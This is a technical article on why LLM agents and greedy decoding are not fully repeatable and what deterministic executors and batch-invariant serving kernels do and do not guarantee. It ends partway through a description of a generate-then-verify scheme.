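# What deterministic execution guarantees when a language model writes the plans

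## What deterministic execution means when a language model writes the plan

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, where it chooses actions, receives their results and chooses again. The model only produces text. Ordinary software, called the executor, carries out that text by calling tools, writing files and sending requests. The plan is the part of the model's output that determines the next action or actions, and it can be anything from one tool call to a whole program.

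An agent that receives the same request twice may plan to search the web on one run and to edit a file straight away on the next. The executor, the program that carries out the plan, can run the same plan the same way every time, because programmers have decades of practice in making ordinary software repeatable. Many agent designs therefore have a variable model write the plan and a fixed program carry it out, with runs that are recorded and can be replayed. This appeals to people worried about safety because the part of the system that touches bank accounts and file systems behaves consistently. How much harm this prevents depends on whether the executor was causing the harm.

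### The agent loop and where runs come apart

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the user's own machine, works. Codex first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the permissions and working directory, and the user's request. A server runs the model on that prompt and returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command that prints a file. Codex runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message instead of a tool call, which can take hundreds of calls for a single user request. A run's trajectory is its full sequence of model outputs, tool calls and tool results.

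Each result becomes part of the next prompt, so a difference anywhere in the loop can carry forward. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, sort agent variability by the layer at which it enters. Their scheme, put in the order of the loop, looks like this:

| Point in the loop | How two runs can come apart | What would hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Different retrieved documents, memory, tool list or instructions | A saved copy of the exact prompt |
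| Model computation | A new model version, or small numerical differences on the server | Fixed weights, software, hardware and grouping of requests |
| Choice of tokens | Random draws | Greedy decoding, or a controlled stream of random numbers |
| Reading the plan | Parser rules, retries, timeouts, fallback paths | Fixed parser, application state and timing |
| Tool result | Live databases, web pages, files, clocks, people | Snapshots or recorded results |

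Making only the executor deterministic addresses how the plan is read and some of the tools, but not the rest of the table.

Some of the variation comes from ordinary bugs. Bolin describes one in Codex's early support for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to language models. The program failed to list the tools in a consistent order. The team cared because this prevented caching and made requests expensive, but it also meant that two users with the same request and the same tools could send the model different prompts.

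Small differences can also matter. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a data agent that writes a database query for customers whose status is "active" on one run, and for those whose status is "active" or "pending" on another. The two queries differ by a few characters but return different sets of customers.

### Tokens, temperature and seeds

A language model writes in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation. At every step it computes a score z for each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A decoder then picks one token, adds it to the text, and the next step begins. Under sampling, the decoder draws at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how evenly the probability spreads:

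p(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy customer-support agent with four possible next actions. At temperature 1, it looks up the order with probability 63.7% and denies the customer's request with probability 1.9%. With the same scores, these probabilities are 86.9% and 0.1% at temperature 0.5, and 45.3% and 7.9% at temperature 2. Greedy decoding, also called temperature zero, always takes the most probable next token. The probability formula is undefined at T = 0, so software has to treat that setting as a special case.

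A model that samples its tokens can, in principle, still repeat its output exactly. Computers usually draw random numbers from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that computes the whole sequence from a starting value called the seed. If two copies of a model have the same weights, prompt, decoder, numerical behaviour and seed, they assign the same probabilities at the first step, draw the same number and pick the same token. Their inputs then match at the next step too, and so on to the end of the text.

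Users of hosted models rarely control all of that. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* describes repeatable sampling as only a "best effort". Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns that responses can differ even when the seed and the identifier of the server configuration match, and that longer outputs are generally less reproducible. Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but rounding errors on the server can still depend on which other requests it processes at the same time. A system has batch invariance if the numerical result of a request does not depend on the other requests in its batch.

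Some providers have begun to remove sampling controls such as temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 that sets the temperature can return an error. OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that no longer affect Claude Opus 4.7. A developer who builds on such a model cannot simply request greedy decoding. The developer still controls the executor, which partly explains why so much discussion of determinism in agents concerns the executor.

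### Deterministic with respect to what

Edward Lee, a computer scientist at Berkeley who works on software that controls physical machines, calls a model deterministic if its initial state and inputs define exactly one behaviour (*Resurrecting Laplace's Demon*, 2016). "Model" here means any description of a system, such as a program or a set of equations, and not specifically a language model. *Determinism* (Lee, 2021) argues that determinism is a property of such descriptions and never of the physical systems they describe. Whether a description is deterministic depends on what it counts as inputs and behaviour, and defining behaviour requires defining an observer.

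This settles practical disputes. Edwards's *On Determinism* gives the example of a C program that reads the current time. Its output may differ between two runs with the same files and arguments, so the program is deterministic only if its inputs include the time and fine details of how fast it runs. Edwards's general condition is that the outputs in the description depend only on the specification and the declared inputs. Everything else may vary, including the implementation and the surroundings, as long as the variation doesn't affect those outputs.

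An agent's executor is deterministic if it produces the same output whenever all its declared inputs are the same. Those inputs include the plan and the state, which covers the files on disk, the rows in the database, the clock reading and anything else the executor consults. The executor can be deterministic even if the agent as a whole is not. An engineer who runs the same plan with the same state gets the same result every time. A customer, who sees only the request as input, may get a different result from the same request because the language model writes a new plan each time.

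*Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, 2026) shows, partly by accident, that the choice of observer can be just as decisive. Dhage constrained two open-weight models to a fixed sequence of four stages, with one permitted tool at each, and measured how many of 100 runs left a trace that exactly matched the most common one. For Qwen-2.5-7B on a contract-classification task, the share of matching runs fell from 79% to 68% after Dhage added the constraints. It fell because the trace included the model's free-text plan, which might say "load_document" on one run and "Load Document" on another, while the tool calls and results hardly varied.

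Dhage then required plans in a fixed format, rejected those that did not conform, and logged the standard form instead of the model's own text. Exact matches rose to 100% in three of the four combinations of task and model, and to 98% in the other. At least part of that improvement came from the change in logging, since the log no longer contained the wording that had differed. Dhage scores success separately because a run can be "deterministic and wrong".

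*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) treats two results as equivalent when they agree on the properties that later steps use. For a coding agent, these might be the tested behaviour, the interfaces affected, new dependencies, security findings and the files changed. Two patches with different code can then count as the same outcome. For most work, this standard is more useful than requiring identical text, but it is riskier because it ignores any difference that nobody thought to list.

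### Repetition, replay and limits

People who call an agent deterministic may want any of three things: bitwise repetition, replay from a record, or limits on what can happen.

Bitwise repetition means that two runs give outputs equal in every bit, a stricter standard than having the same meaning or the same score. It is useful for testing because if the output changes when only one thing has been modified, the engineer knows to look at that modification. Engineers cannot infer from it whether the output is good or how the output will change when the input changes slightly. Lee's 2016 talk illustrates this second limit with the chaotic systems Edward Lorenz studied, whose equations are deterministic but whose long-run behaviour nobody can usefully predict. Similarly, a model that repeats itself exactly on one prompt may write a completely different plan if someone adds a comma to the prompt.

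Replay means running the executor again on the recorded model and tool outputs, without calling the model. An engineer can therefore reconstruct what an agent did even if the model would now respond differently. Calling the model again is a rerun, which may produce a different plan. Records also help an agent recover from a crash, because the executor can save checkpoints, which are states from which a run can resume. If recovery might send a request twice, the executor can attach an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiver recognise a repeat and avoid acting on it again.

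Authors also use "replay" more loosely. *Good to Go* (2026) presents a system for periodic tasks that records an agent's tool calls on the first run, turns them into a template and then repeats the same steps without calling the model. In tests, the sequence of tools was identical across 100 consecutive repeats, and tasks that run every 30 minutes used 99.86% fewer tokens. The system fixes the plan, which most executors don't do. However, it guarantees only the sequence of steps, so a mistake in the recorded sequence recurs in every replay. If recording, validation or replay fails, the system hands the task back to the language model, and the sequence is no longer guaranteed.

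A different guarantee limits what can happen but allows the output to vary. *SafeRun* (2026), which covers training plans for runners, uses the language model only to interpret what the runner wants and call a predefined solver. The solver enforces hard safety rules and balances softer goals such as variety. The paper describes this as determinism and reports a 100% safety score. However, the runner's safety depends on the content of the rules, since a solver that allowed a dangerous weekly mileage would be just as deterministic. Mandl and colleagues generalise the arrangement by letting the model and its tools take any route inside a bounded region, with a fixed check at the exit to decide whether the result takes effect. They do not count it as a failure if different runs yield different acceptable results.

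A system can achieve one of these aims without the others. An agent with bitwise repetition but no limits could delete the same database every time it received the same prompt, while one with good limits might never delete anything, even if it never produced the same text twice.

### How much harm a deterministic executor removes

A standard result in probability, the law of total variance, makes the division of labour exact. Let P be the plan, and let Y equal 1 if the run ends in harm and 0 if it does not. Suppose the state s is the same at the start of every run. Then

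Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | P)] + Var(E[Y | P])

Write h(P) for the chance of harm when the executor carries out plan P from state s. Because Y is always 0 or 1, the formula becomes

Var(Y) = E[h(P)(1 − h(P))] + Var(h(P))

The term E[h(P)(1 − h(P))] is the execution variance, the average uncertainty that remains once the plan is known. The term Var(h(P)) is the plan variance, which measures how much the chance of harm differs from one plan to another. With a deterministic executor and a fixed state, any given plan either always ends in harm or never does, so every h(P) is 0 or 1. The execution variance is then zero, leaving only the plan variance.

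Researchers who evaluate language models already use the same law. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of test scores into a part due to the choice of questions and a part due to the model's sampling. *Brittlebench* (2026) applies the law to a yes-or-no outcome, whether an answer is correct, and separates the effects of the test item, the wording of the prompt and the individual run. For agents, we split the variance at the plan instead, so the model's sampling belongs to the part that the executor can't influence.

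In an invented example, a model writes a good plan 98% of the time and a harmful one 2% of the time. An unreliable executor turns 0.5% of good plans into harm at random, and harmful plans always do harm. The rate of harm is 0.98 × 0.005 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.0249, or 2.49%. With an executor that always carries out good plans correctly, the rate falls to 2%.

The drop to 2% came from the new executor's correctness, not its determinism. Suppose the executor has a bug that makes it cause harm on the same good plans every time, such as those with an apostrophe in a file name, and that these plans make up 0.5% of the good ones. The executor is fully deterministic, but the rate of harm is still 2.49%, because the variance has moved from the execution term to the plan term. An executor that turns every plan into harm is also deterministic, and it has no variance of any kind.

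Suppose we add a rule that blocks three quarters of the harmful plans before they reach the executor. For simplicity, we assume that it never blocks a good plan and that a blocked plan does no harm. With the correct executor, harm falls to 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

| Executor and rule | Rate of harm | Execution variance | Plan variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at random on 0.5% of good plans | 2.49% | 0.0049 | 0.0194 |
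| Deterministic, with a bug that hits a fixed 0.5% of good plans | 2.49% | 0 | 0.0243 |
| Deterministic and correct | 2.00% | 0 | 0.0196 |
| Deterministic, turns every plan into harm | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Fails at random on 0.5% of good plans, with the rule | 0.99% | 0.0049 | 0.0049 |
| Deterministic and correct, with the rule | 0.50% | 0 | 0.0050 |

With these numbers, adding the rule to the unreliable executor reduces harm more than switching to a perfect executor without the rule, but that ranking depends on the numbers. If the original executor had ruined 5% of good plans, harm would have started at 6.9%, and a correct executor would have removed most of it. Finding out which case applies to a given agent takes measurement, because it can't be inferred from the word "deterministic" in a product description.

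The guarantee also depends on the state staying fixed. A plan to refund a customer's latest order may be harmless on Monday but a mistake on Tuesday, after a new order has come in, even though the executor handles the plan in exactly the same way. If the state varies between runs, some execution variance remains even with a fully deterministic executor.

The formula also simplifies a run to one plan followed by one execution, while a real agent alternates between planning and executing many times. If a tool fails at random on the first step, its error message enters the prompt and the model writes its next plan in response, so randomness in execution causes variation in the plans. A more reliable executor may therefore improve later plans as well, which the simple example leaves out.

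Determinism is useful in the case of the apostrophe bug because the same plan fails from the same state every time, so an engineer can reproduce, find and repair the fault. The harm doesn't fall until someone makes that repair. In a related argument about machines, Lee says that deterministic models do not remove the need for fault-tolerant designs, but make it much clearer what a fault is.

Any claim that an agent executes deterministically leaves open what its builders held fixed, which harms this ruled out, and what could still vary.

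## One thousand identical requests: why greedy decoding still varies

In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They used greedy decoding, which draws no random numbers, and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. Their post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

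All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at token 103, when giving Feynman's birthplace. There, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", both of which are true. Most of the branching came later, since 992 answers were still identical after the first split.

The weights, the prompt and the decoding rule stayed the same throughout. The order in which the server's GPUs added up numbers did not.

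### Sums that depend on their order

Computers usually store fractions in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Rounding happens after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a calculator keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

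Language models mostly run in BF16, a 16-bit format that stores 7 binary digits after the leading 1. FP16, also 16-bit, stores 10, and the 32-bit FP32 stores 23. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the order of addition changes a BF16 total, using the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. The two small numbers add up to 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so adding the 1 last gives 1.0078. If the 1 comes first, each small number is less than half the gap and is rounded away, leaving exactly 1. FP32 gives the same total in either order here, but with 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, the last bits of an FP32 total also depend on the order.

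Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and each number in the resulting matrix is a sum of products, often thousands of them. If the order of addition changes between requests, it can therefore affect the result in many places.

### The theory of racing threads

The popular explanation was that GPU threads finish in random order. A GPU divides its work among thousands of parallel threads. If each thread adds its share to a common total as soon as it finishes, the order of the additions depends on which threads finish first. Willison (2025), a software developer who follows language models closely, admits in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a short note on the post of the same name, that he, like many others, had believed this.

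He's post tests the idea by multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times. The multiplication uses floating-point numbers and many threads, so racing threads should produce some differences. All the results were bitwise identical, because the kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on the GPU, fixes in advance which threads work on each number in the output and the order in which their contributions are combined. That order stays the same no matter when each thread finishes.

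The theory does hold for kernels that use atomic additions, which let several threads add to the same place in memory without overwriting each other, but in whatever order they arrive. According to He's post, a model generating text usually performs no atomic additions. They are more common in training, where some versions of the attention operation use them to compute gradients. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) explains that one older way of multiplying matrices also uses them. Classic "split-K" kernels cut a long sum into segments, give the segments to different parts of the GPU and merge the partial sums by atomic addition. A server that runs such a kernel can return different bits even when it processes the same batch twice.

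### What other people's requests change

To produce one token, a GPU has to read the model's weights from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. One read can serve many requests, so servers process requests in batches. Requests arrive and finish all the time, so the batch size changes with the load.

The fastest way to multiply two matrices depends on their dimensions, one of which is the batch size. With a large batch, there are enough output numbers for each GPU core to compute several, working through each sum from beginning to end. With a single request, there may be too few to keep all the cores busy, so the software may split each sum into pieces and divide them among the cores.

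In BF16, a core that adds 1, 0, 0.0016 and 0.0027 from left to right gets 1. If two cores add half the terms each, the first gets 1 and the second gets 0.0043, and adding those gives 1.0078. The same request would get one result when it ran alongside many others and the other result at a quiet hour. Real GPUs keep more digits while adding, so the first discrepancy is much smaller, but it then passes through dozens of layers of further arithmetic.

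In this account, each kernel is deterministic given the whole batch. But a customer sees only one request, and the other requests in the batch are an undeclared input that changes from second to second, so the server lacks batch invariance. Hydari and Iqbal point out that setting a fixed seed doesn't fix this.

Changing the batch doesn't always change the answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a small check with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, on the open-source serving engine vLLM. One prompt ran alone, then in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies of itself, and then among 128 mixed prompts. Only the batch of 8 produced a different text, starting at token 58. One prompt under five conditions is too small a test to show how often divergence happens. Reusing saved work from an earlier prompt can also alter the order of summation, even when the server handles requests one at a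 time, according to *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026).

### From a rounding error to a different answer

Greedy decoding hides most numerical differences. If the best token leads the second best by a wide margin, a change in the fifth decimal place of its score has no effect on the text. The text can vary when the two scores are so close that such a small change reverses their order.

Yuan and colleagues report the probabilities at a point where two runs of the same question diverged. In one run, "know" had 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%. In the first run, the two words' scores therefore differed by ln(49.75/43.91) ≈ 0.125. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a score in that range moves by 0.125 if it rounds the other way, which is probably what happened here. Cooper and colleagues later found a median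 gap of 0.125 at the first differing token when BF16 runs diverged between two GPUs.

After that token, rounding matters much less. One run continues a text that contains "know" and the other a text that contains "have", so the model is likely to continue them differently even with perfect arithmetic. Each new token goes back into the input, so the texts rarely rejoin.

This hardly matters for Feynman's birthplace, but in an agent the near-tie may be between two tool names, or between the two customer queries in Hydari and Iqbal's example.

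### Three operations to repair

The remedy in He's post is to keep the order of summation the same regardless of the batch. Many steps in a language model handle each number separately, so they need no change. The remedy applies to the three kinds of operation that add many numbers together.

The first, RMSNorm, keeps the numbers inside the model at a manageable size. Each token has a vector of n numbers x₁ … xₙ, and RMSNorm computes

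yᵢ = wᵢ xᵢ / √((x₁² + … + xₙ²)/n + ε)

where the weights wᵢ come from training and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The sum of squares is the sensitive part. When a batch holds many tokens, each core can take a whole vector and add its squares in a fixed order. When there are fewer tokens than cores, a fast kernel splits each vector among several cores, which changes the order. The batch-invariant version gives each vector to one core at every batch size and leaves the spare cores idle.

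Matrix multiplication has the same problem on a larger scale. Each entry in the result is a sum of K terms, and for small batches a library may cut that sum into segments, which is called split-K. Depending on the size of the matrices, libraries also use different instructions on the GPU's tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers at once. He and colleagues used one configuration, without split-K, for every size. Cooper and colleagues show that split-K can be kept. Their kernels cut the sum at points that depend only on K, and a second kernel adds the partial sums in ascending order, so the order of addition is the same for any batch of up to 64 requests.

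Attention is harder because, for each new token, the model takes a weighted average over all the earlier tokens, of which there may be many thousands. During generation, each request has only one new token at a time, so engines keep the GPU busy by dividing the earlier tokens among cores. They normally choose the number of pieces according to how many cores are free, which depends on the other requests. A text of 1,000 tokens might go to four cores in pieces of 250, or to two cores in pieces of 500. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the pieces. If the size is 256, the same text always splits into 256, 256, 256 and 232 tokens, however busy the server is.

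With all three repairs in place, the 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. This is strong evidence for the diagnosis, because the team changed the order of summation but not the model, prompt or decoding rule. An agent that sends the same first prompt to such a server gets the same first plan, so the plan variance in the variance formula is zero at that step.

### Number formats and the length of the answer

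The Feynman experiment counts different texts but doesn't measure whether any of them were worse. Yuan and colleagues had studied that question three months earlier. They ran four open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming benchmarks, using greedy decoding under 12 set-ups combining two types of Nvidia GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They repeated everything in BF16, FP16 and FP32. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and could use up to 32,768 tokens. The other two were limited to 2,048.

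The results below are for AIME'24, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. The accuracy columns give the standard deviation of the score across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points. The last column gives the standard deviation of answer length for each problem, averaged over the problems.

| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Length in tokens, BF16 |
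|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 |

The first figure is close to the standard deviation of the share of heads in 30 tosses of a fair coin, which is 9.1 percentage points. Changing the hardware and the batch size therefore moved this model's score about as much as deciding every problem by a coin toss would have. The estimate is rough because it rests on 12 set-ups and each problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's figure was 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32. Much of the variation in individual answers averages out over a large benchmark, but it still matters to someone who needs one particular answer, or for an agent with one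 particular task.

The two reasoning models varied far more than the others. They generate longer texts, so they encounter more near-ties, and Yuan and colleagues also found that the models' two most likely tokens often had very similar probabilities. On MATH500, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B produced different texts for more than 90% of the problems in BF16, against 2.2% in FP32. The few FP32 divergences also tended to come later in the text.

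Token probabilities generally varied more on four GPUs than on two, perhaps because spreading a calculation over more devices allows the numbers to be added in more orders. They also varied slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S.

Scores also vary between set-ups under random sampling. Yuan and colleagues also sampled several answers per problem at temperature 0.7 and compared the average scores across six set-ups. For the same DeepSeek model on MATH500, the standard deviation was 0.32 points in BF16 and 0.10 in FP32. On AIME'24, with 64 samples per problem, FP32 varied more than BF16, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.37. Yuan and colleagues attribute this reversal to the small number of problems, and it suggests that the sampling results are weaker evidence than the greedy ones.

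Running everything in FP32 would take about twice the memory and time. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, a compromise that stores most of the weights in BF16 and converts each layer's weights to FP32 just before using them, so all the arithmetic runs at the higher precision. Fewer than 3.4% of examples then diverged, and memory use was 34% lower than with full FP32. LayerCast reduces rounding errors, but the order of addition can still change, so different answers are less likely but still possible. The batch-invariant kernels keep the order of addition constant but retain BF16's coarser rounding.

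### Why some models vary more than others

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found little sign that the more variable models have noisier arithmetic. They ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on three types of Nvidia GPU and on Huawei's Ascend 910, an AI accelerator. They ran each of ten questions from a general-knowledge benchmark 50 times in BF16, alongside other randomly chosen questions. They compared the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step, rather than the texts, up to the point where any run diverged.

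Around 90% of these probabilities moved by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and around 1% moved by as much as 5%. The first figure is weak evidence of stability, because most of the ten leading tokens have almost no chance of appearing. Probabilities between roughly 0.2 and 0.8 varied substantially. The variation was similar across all four models, all four chips, and versions of Google's Gemma 3 ranging from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

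The explanation lies in the formula that turns scores into probabilities. The scores themselves varied by about the same amount everywhere. With only two possible tokens, the probability of the first is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂)))

If the gap between the scores, z₁ − z₂, rises by 0.1, a probability of 50% becomes 52.5%, while a probability of 99% becomes 99.1%. The same numerical error therefore changes the probability much more when the model is undecided than when it is confident.

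Models therefore differ in stability mainly because some have more frequent near-ties between the most likely next tokens and some write longer answers. Fu and colleagues suggest that one run, with its token probabilities saved, might be enough to estimate how unstable an answer is. This would save developers from repeating each request hundreds of times.

Like Yuan and colleagues, they partly attribute the changing order of addition to thread scheduling. Their results can be explained without it, because the accompanying questions changed from run to run and differed in length. The matrix shapes therefore probably changed even though the number of requests in the batch did not.

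Fu and colleagues saw more variation with larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues saw more with smaller ones, but they were measuring different things. Fu's team held the hardware fixed and changed the accompanying requests. Yuan's team compared batch sizes by how much the probabilities moved when the number of GPUs changed. Fu's team used only single GPUs, so neither result shows what would happen in a large data centre that has both kinds of variation at once.

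### Different GPUs, different arithmetic

Batch-invariant kernels make an answer repeatable on one type of GPU, but a company that rents computing power may get an A100 one day and an H100 the next. Cooper and colleagues ran three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on an A100, an L40S and an H100, which use Nvidia's Ampere, Ada and Hopper architectures. They used greedy decoding and kept the software, prompts and batch size of 32 the same. Depending on the model and benchmark, the models produced different text on at least two of the GPUs for 31% to 100% of the problems, with a median of about 85%.

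They also compared runs with different seeds on the same GPU. The seed should not affect greedy decoding, but changing it coincided with changes in how the problems were batched. In ten of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, 6% to 25% of the comparisons showed a difference, and in the other two none did.

One reason different GPUs give different results is that software libraries choose different kernels for different chips. When Cooper and colleagues ran an automatic search for the fastest configuration on three GPUs, it chose the same one on all three for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating the search on a single GPU changed the result for one shape, because the leading candidates were almost equally fast.

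The other reason is the hardware. Tensor cores don't follow the international standard for floating-point addition, and Nvidia doesn't publish exactly how they add. *Hawkeye* (2026) infers their behavior from tests. Hopper's tensor cores add a group of 16 products to the running total in one stage, keeping 25 binary digits. Ampere's do it in two stages and keep 24. The same kernel, adding in the same nominal order, could therefore give different bits on the two chips.

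Cooper and colleagues built kernels called ReproFuse that avoid tensor cores for these sums. ReproFuse uses the GPU's ordinary multiply-and-add instructions, which follow the standard to the last bit, and chooses its configuration from the shape of the matrices alone. In seven test multiplications, its results were bitwise identical on all three GPUs. LayerCast's results differed across the GPUs in all seven, though only by tiny amounts.

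In complete runs, LayerCast still produced different text on up to 0.51% of problems. ReproFuse produced a difference on one problem in one of the twelve combinations. The difference began at one of the benchmark's 381,426 tokens, where two candidates were exactly tied on the H100 and almost tied on the other GPUs. The final answer was the same. The researchers traced the difference to the attention kernel, which ReproFuse doesn't replace, so its exact guarantee covers the matrix multiplications but not the whole model. The text almost always matched between the H100 and the A100 or L40S, but the gap between the two leading scores was bit-for-bit identical at fewer than 10% of positions.

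The same experiment shows why better precision alone never quite solves the problem. The gap between the two best scores was usually large, with a median between 4 and 19 depending on the model. At about 1% of positions it was below 0.1, and under that level the share of positions shrank in proportion to the gap. In BF16, switching GPU typically changed the gap by 0.063. About 0.63% of positions have a gap smaller than that, and in half of those cases the change goes in the direction that swaps the tokens. This gives a chance p of roughly 0.3% per token. Over L tokens, the chance of at least one swap is

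1 − (1 − p)^L

which is about 96% for an answer of 1,000 tokens. With LayerCast the typical change is around 0.00003, p falls to 0.00015%, and the chance over 1,000 tokens is about 0.15%. This is a simplified version of a calculation by Cooper and colleagues, who used the full range of measured changes. Their predictions were typically about 1.5 times the measured rate, which is close for rates that ran from 0.08% to 100%. It also bears out Fu's suggestion that instability can be estimated from the scores.

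Agents write far more than 1,000 tokens. By the same calculation, a 100,000-token run with LayerCast would have about a 14% chance of diverging when moved to another type of GPU. Making the arithmetic ten times more precise would make swaps ten times rarer, but only identical arithmetic would rule them out.

Cooper and colleagues also found that the date in the prompt could be mistaken for a hardware effect. The standard prompt format for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, and some of their test runs went past midnight, so the later prompts contained a different date. In some comparisons, this alone made as many as 37.6% of the problems appear to diverge because of the hardware. They had to hold the date constant before they could measure anything else.

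### Models that ignore the temperature setting

All these experiments used open-weight models on hardware that the researchers controlled. Customers cannot repeat them in the same way on hosted models that have dropped the temperature setting. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature from their requests unless they have turned reasoning off, which GPT-6 Astra doesn't allow. Claude Opus 5 rejects temperature and two related settings, so *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) had to test it with Anthropic's default sampling.

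*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) requested greedy decoding from 205 models and found that 33 offered no control over temperature. Of these, 27 belonged to OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 family. Another 25 did not accept a seed.

*Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave language models a graduate economics exam, explains that OpenAI's own service returns an error if a request to one of its reasoning models sets the temperature, so the developer at least knows the setting was refused. The study sent its requests through an intermediary, which accepted the setting without an error and let the model sample as usual. DeepSeek's documentation says that setting the temperature for its reasoning model also has no effect and causes no error. In either case, a developer could log "temperature 0" for every run while the model was choosing its tokens at random.

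## Serving engines that return the same bits every time

Within two weeks of He's post on the Feynman requests, the developers of SGLang, an open-source serving engine, had built the post's batch-invariant kernels into a mode that users switch on with a single flag. They had to change more than the kernels, because the order in which a GPU adds numbers can also depend on how the engine groups requests, cuts up long prompts and saves intermediate results for later requests.

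### Cutting prompts in the same places

An engine first processes the prompt many tokens at a time, in a phase called prefill, and then generates the answer one token at a time, in a phase called decode. For every token, the model computes vectors called keys and values. Attention needs these vectors at all later steps, so the engine stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them.

Engines split prefill into chunks so that one long prompt doesn't hold up other requests. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the example of two 6,000-token prompts and a maximum chunk of 8,192 tokens. SGLang would normally fill the first chunk with the whole first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second. If the first prompt were 1,000 tokens shorter, the chunk would include 3,192 tokens of the second, so where the engine cuts a prompt can depend on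 the length of another user's prompt. In deterministic mode, attention works on pieces of 2,048 tokens, and the engine cuts prompts only at multiples of that number. The second prompt therefore contributes exactly 2,048 tokens to the first chunk in both cases.

LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, tested its deterministic mode on Qwen3-8B with 50 trials per test. One 2,048-token prompt produced 18 different outputs in normal mode, but with deterministic mode on, each prompt produced the same output in every trial.

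Deterministic runs took between 24% and 46% longer than normal ones with the two faster attention libraries, and 34.35% longer on average. The first Thinking Machines version was 61.5% slower than normal, although in a different test. LMSYS still recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The mode initially excluded mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, and it supported at most two GPUs working together. SGLang's current documentation includes a mixture-of-experts example and also lists support for Intel and Huawei chips.

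vLLM, the other widely used open-source engine, has a similar mode that remains in beta. An earlier version of its documentation, vLLM's *batch invariance*, required an Nvidia H100 or newer. The current one, vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, also covers older Nvidia GPUs back to the A100 generation, AMD's Instinct GPUs and Intel GPUs. The developers have tested it on several dozen models, from small Qwen3 models to DeepSeek-V3. When several GPUs share a model, the mode requires the blocks of numbers they add together to be a multiple of 16 bytes. With other sizes, vLLM may switch between two methods of addition depending on the batch size.

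### Generating first and checking afterwards

Both modes apply to the whole server. Gond, Kamath and colleagues object in *LLM-42* (SOSP 2026) that a single request for a deterministic answer can therefore slow down all the others. In their test, ten ordinary requests to Llama-3.1-8B together produced 845 tokens per second, and adding an eleventh raised the total to 931. When the eleventh needed a deterministic answer, SGLang had to run the whole batch on batch-invariant kernels, and the total fell to about 415.

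Their alternative relies on the fact that rounding differences seldom change a token. The engine generates tokens at full speed and checks them afterwards:

1. It processes the prompt without mixing it with other prompts, so the first token is repeatable.
2. It generates a fixed number of further tokens in ordinary mixed batches, but doesn't yet send them to the user.
3. It runs the model again over this whole window of tokens in one pass. The window always has the same length, with dummy tokens as padding if necessary, so the kernels always add in the same order.
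4. If the second pass gives the same tokens, the engine releases them, plus one new token that the second pass produces.
5. If a token differs, the engine keeps everything before it, substitutes the token from the second pass and discards the rest. This is the rollback.
6. In both cases, it overwrites the stored keys and values with those from the second pass, and generation continues from there.

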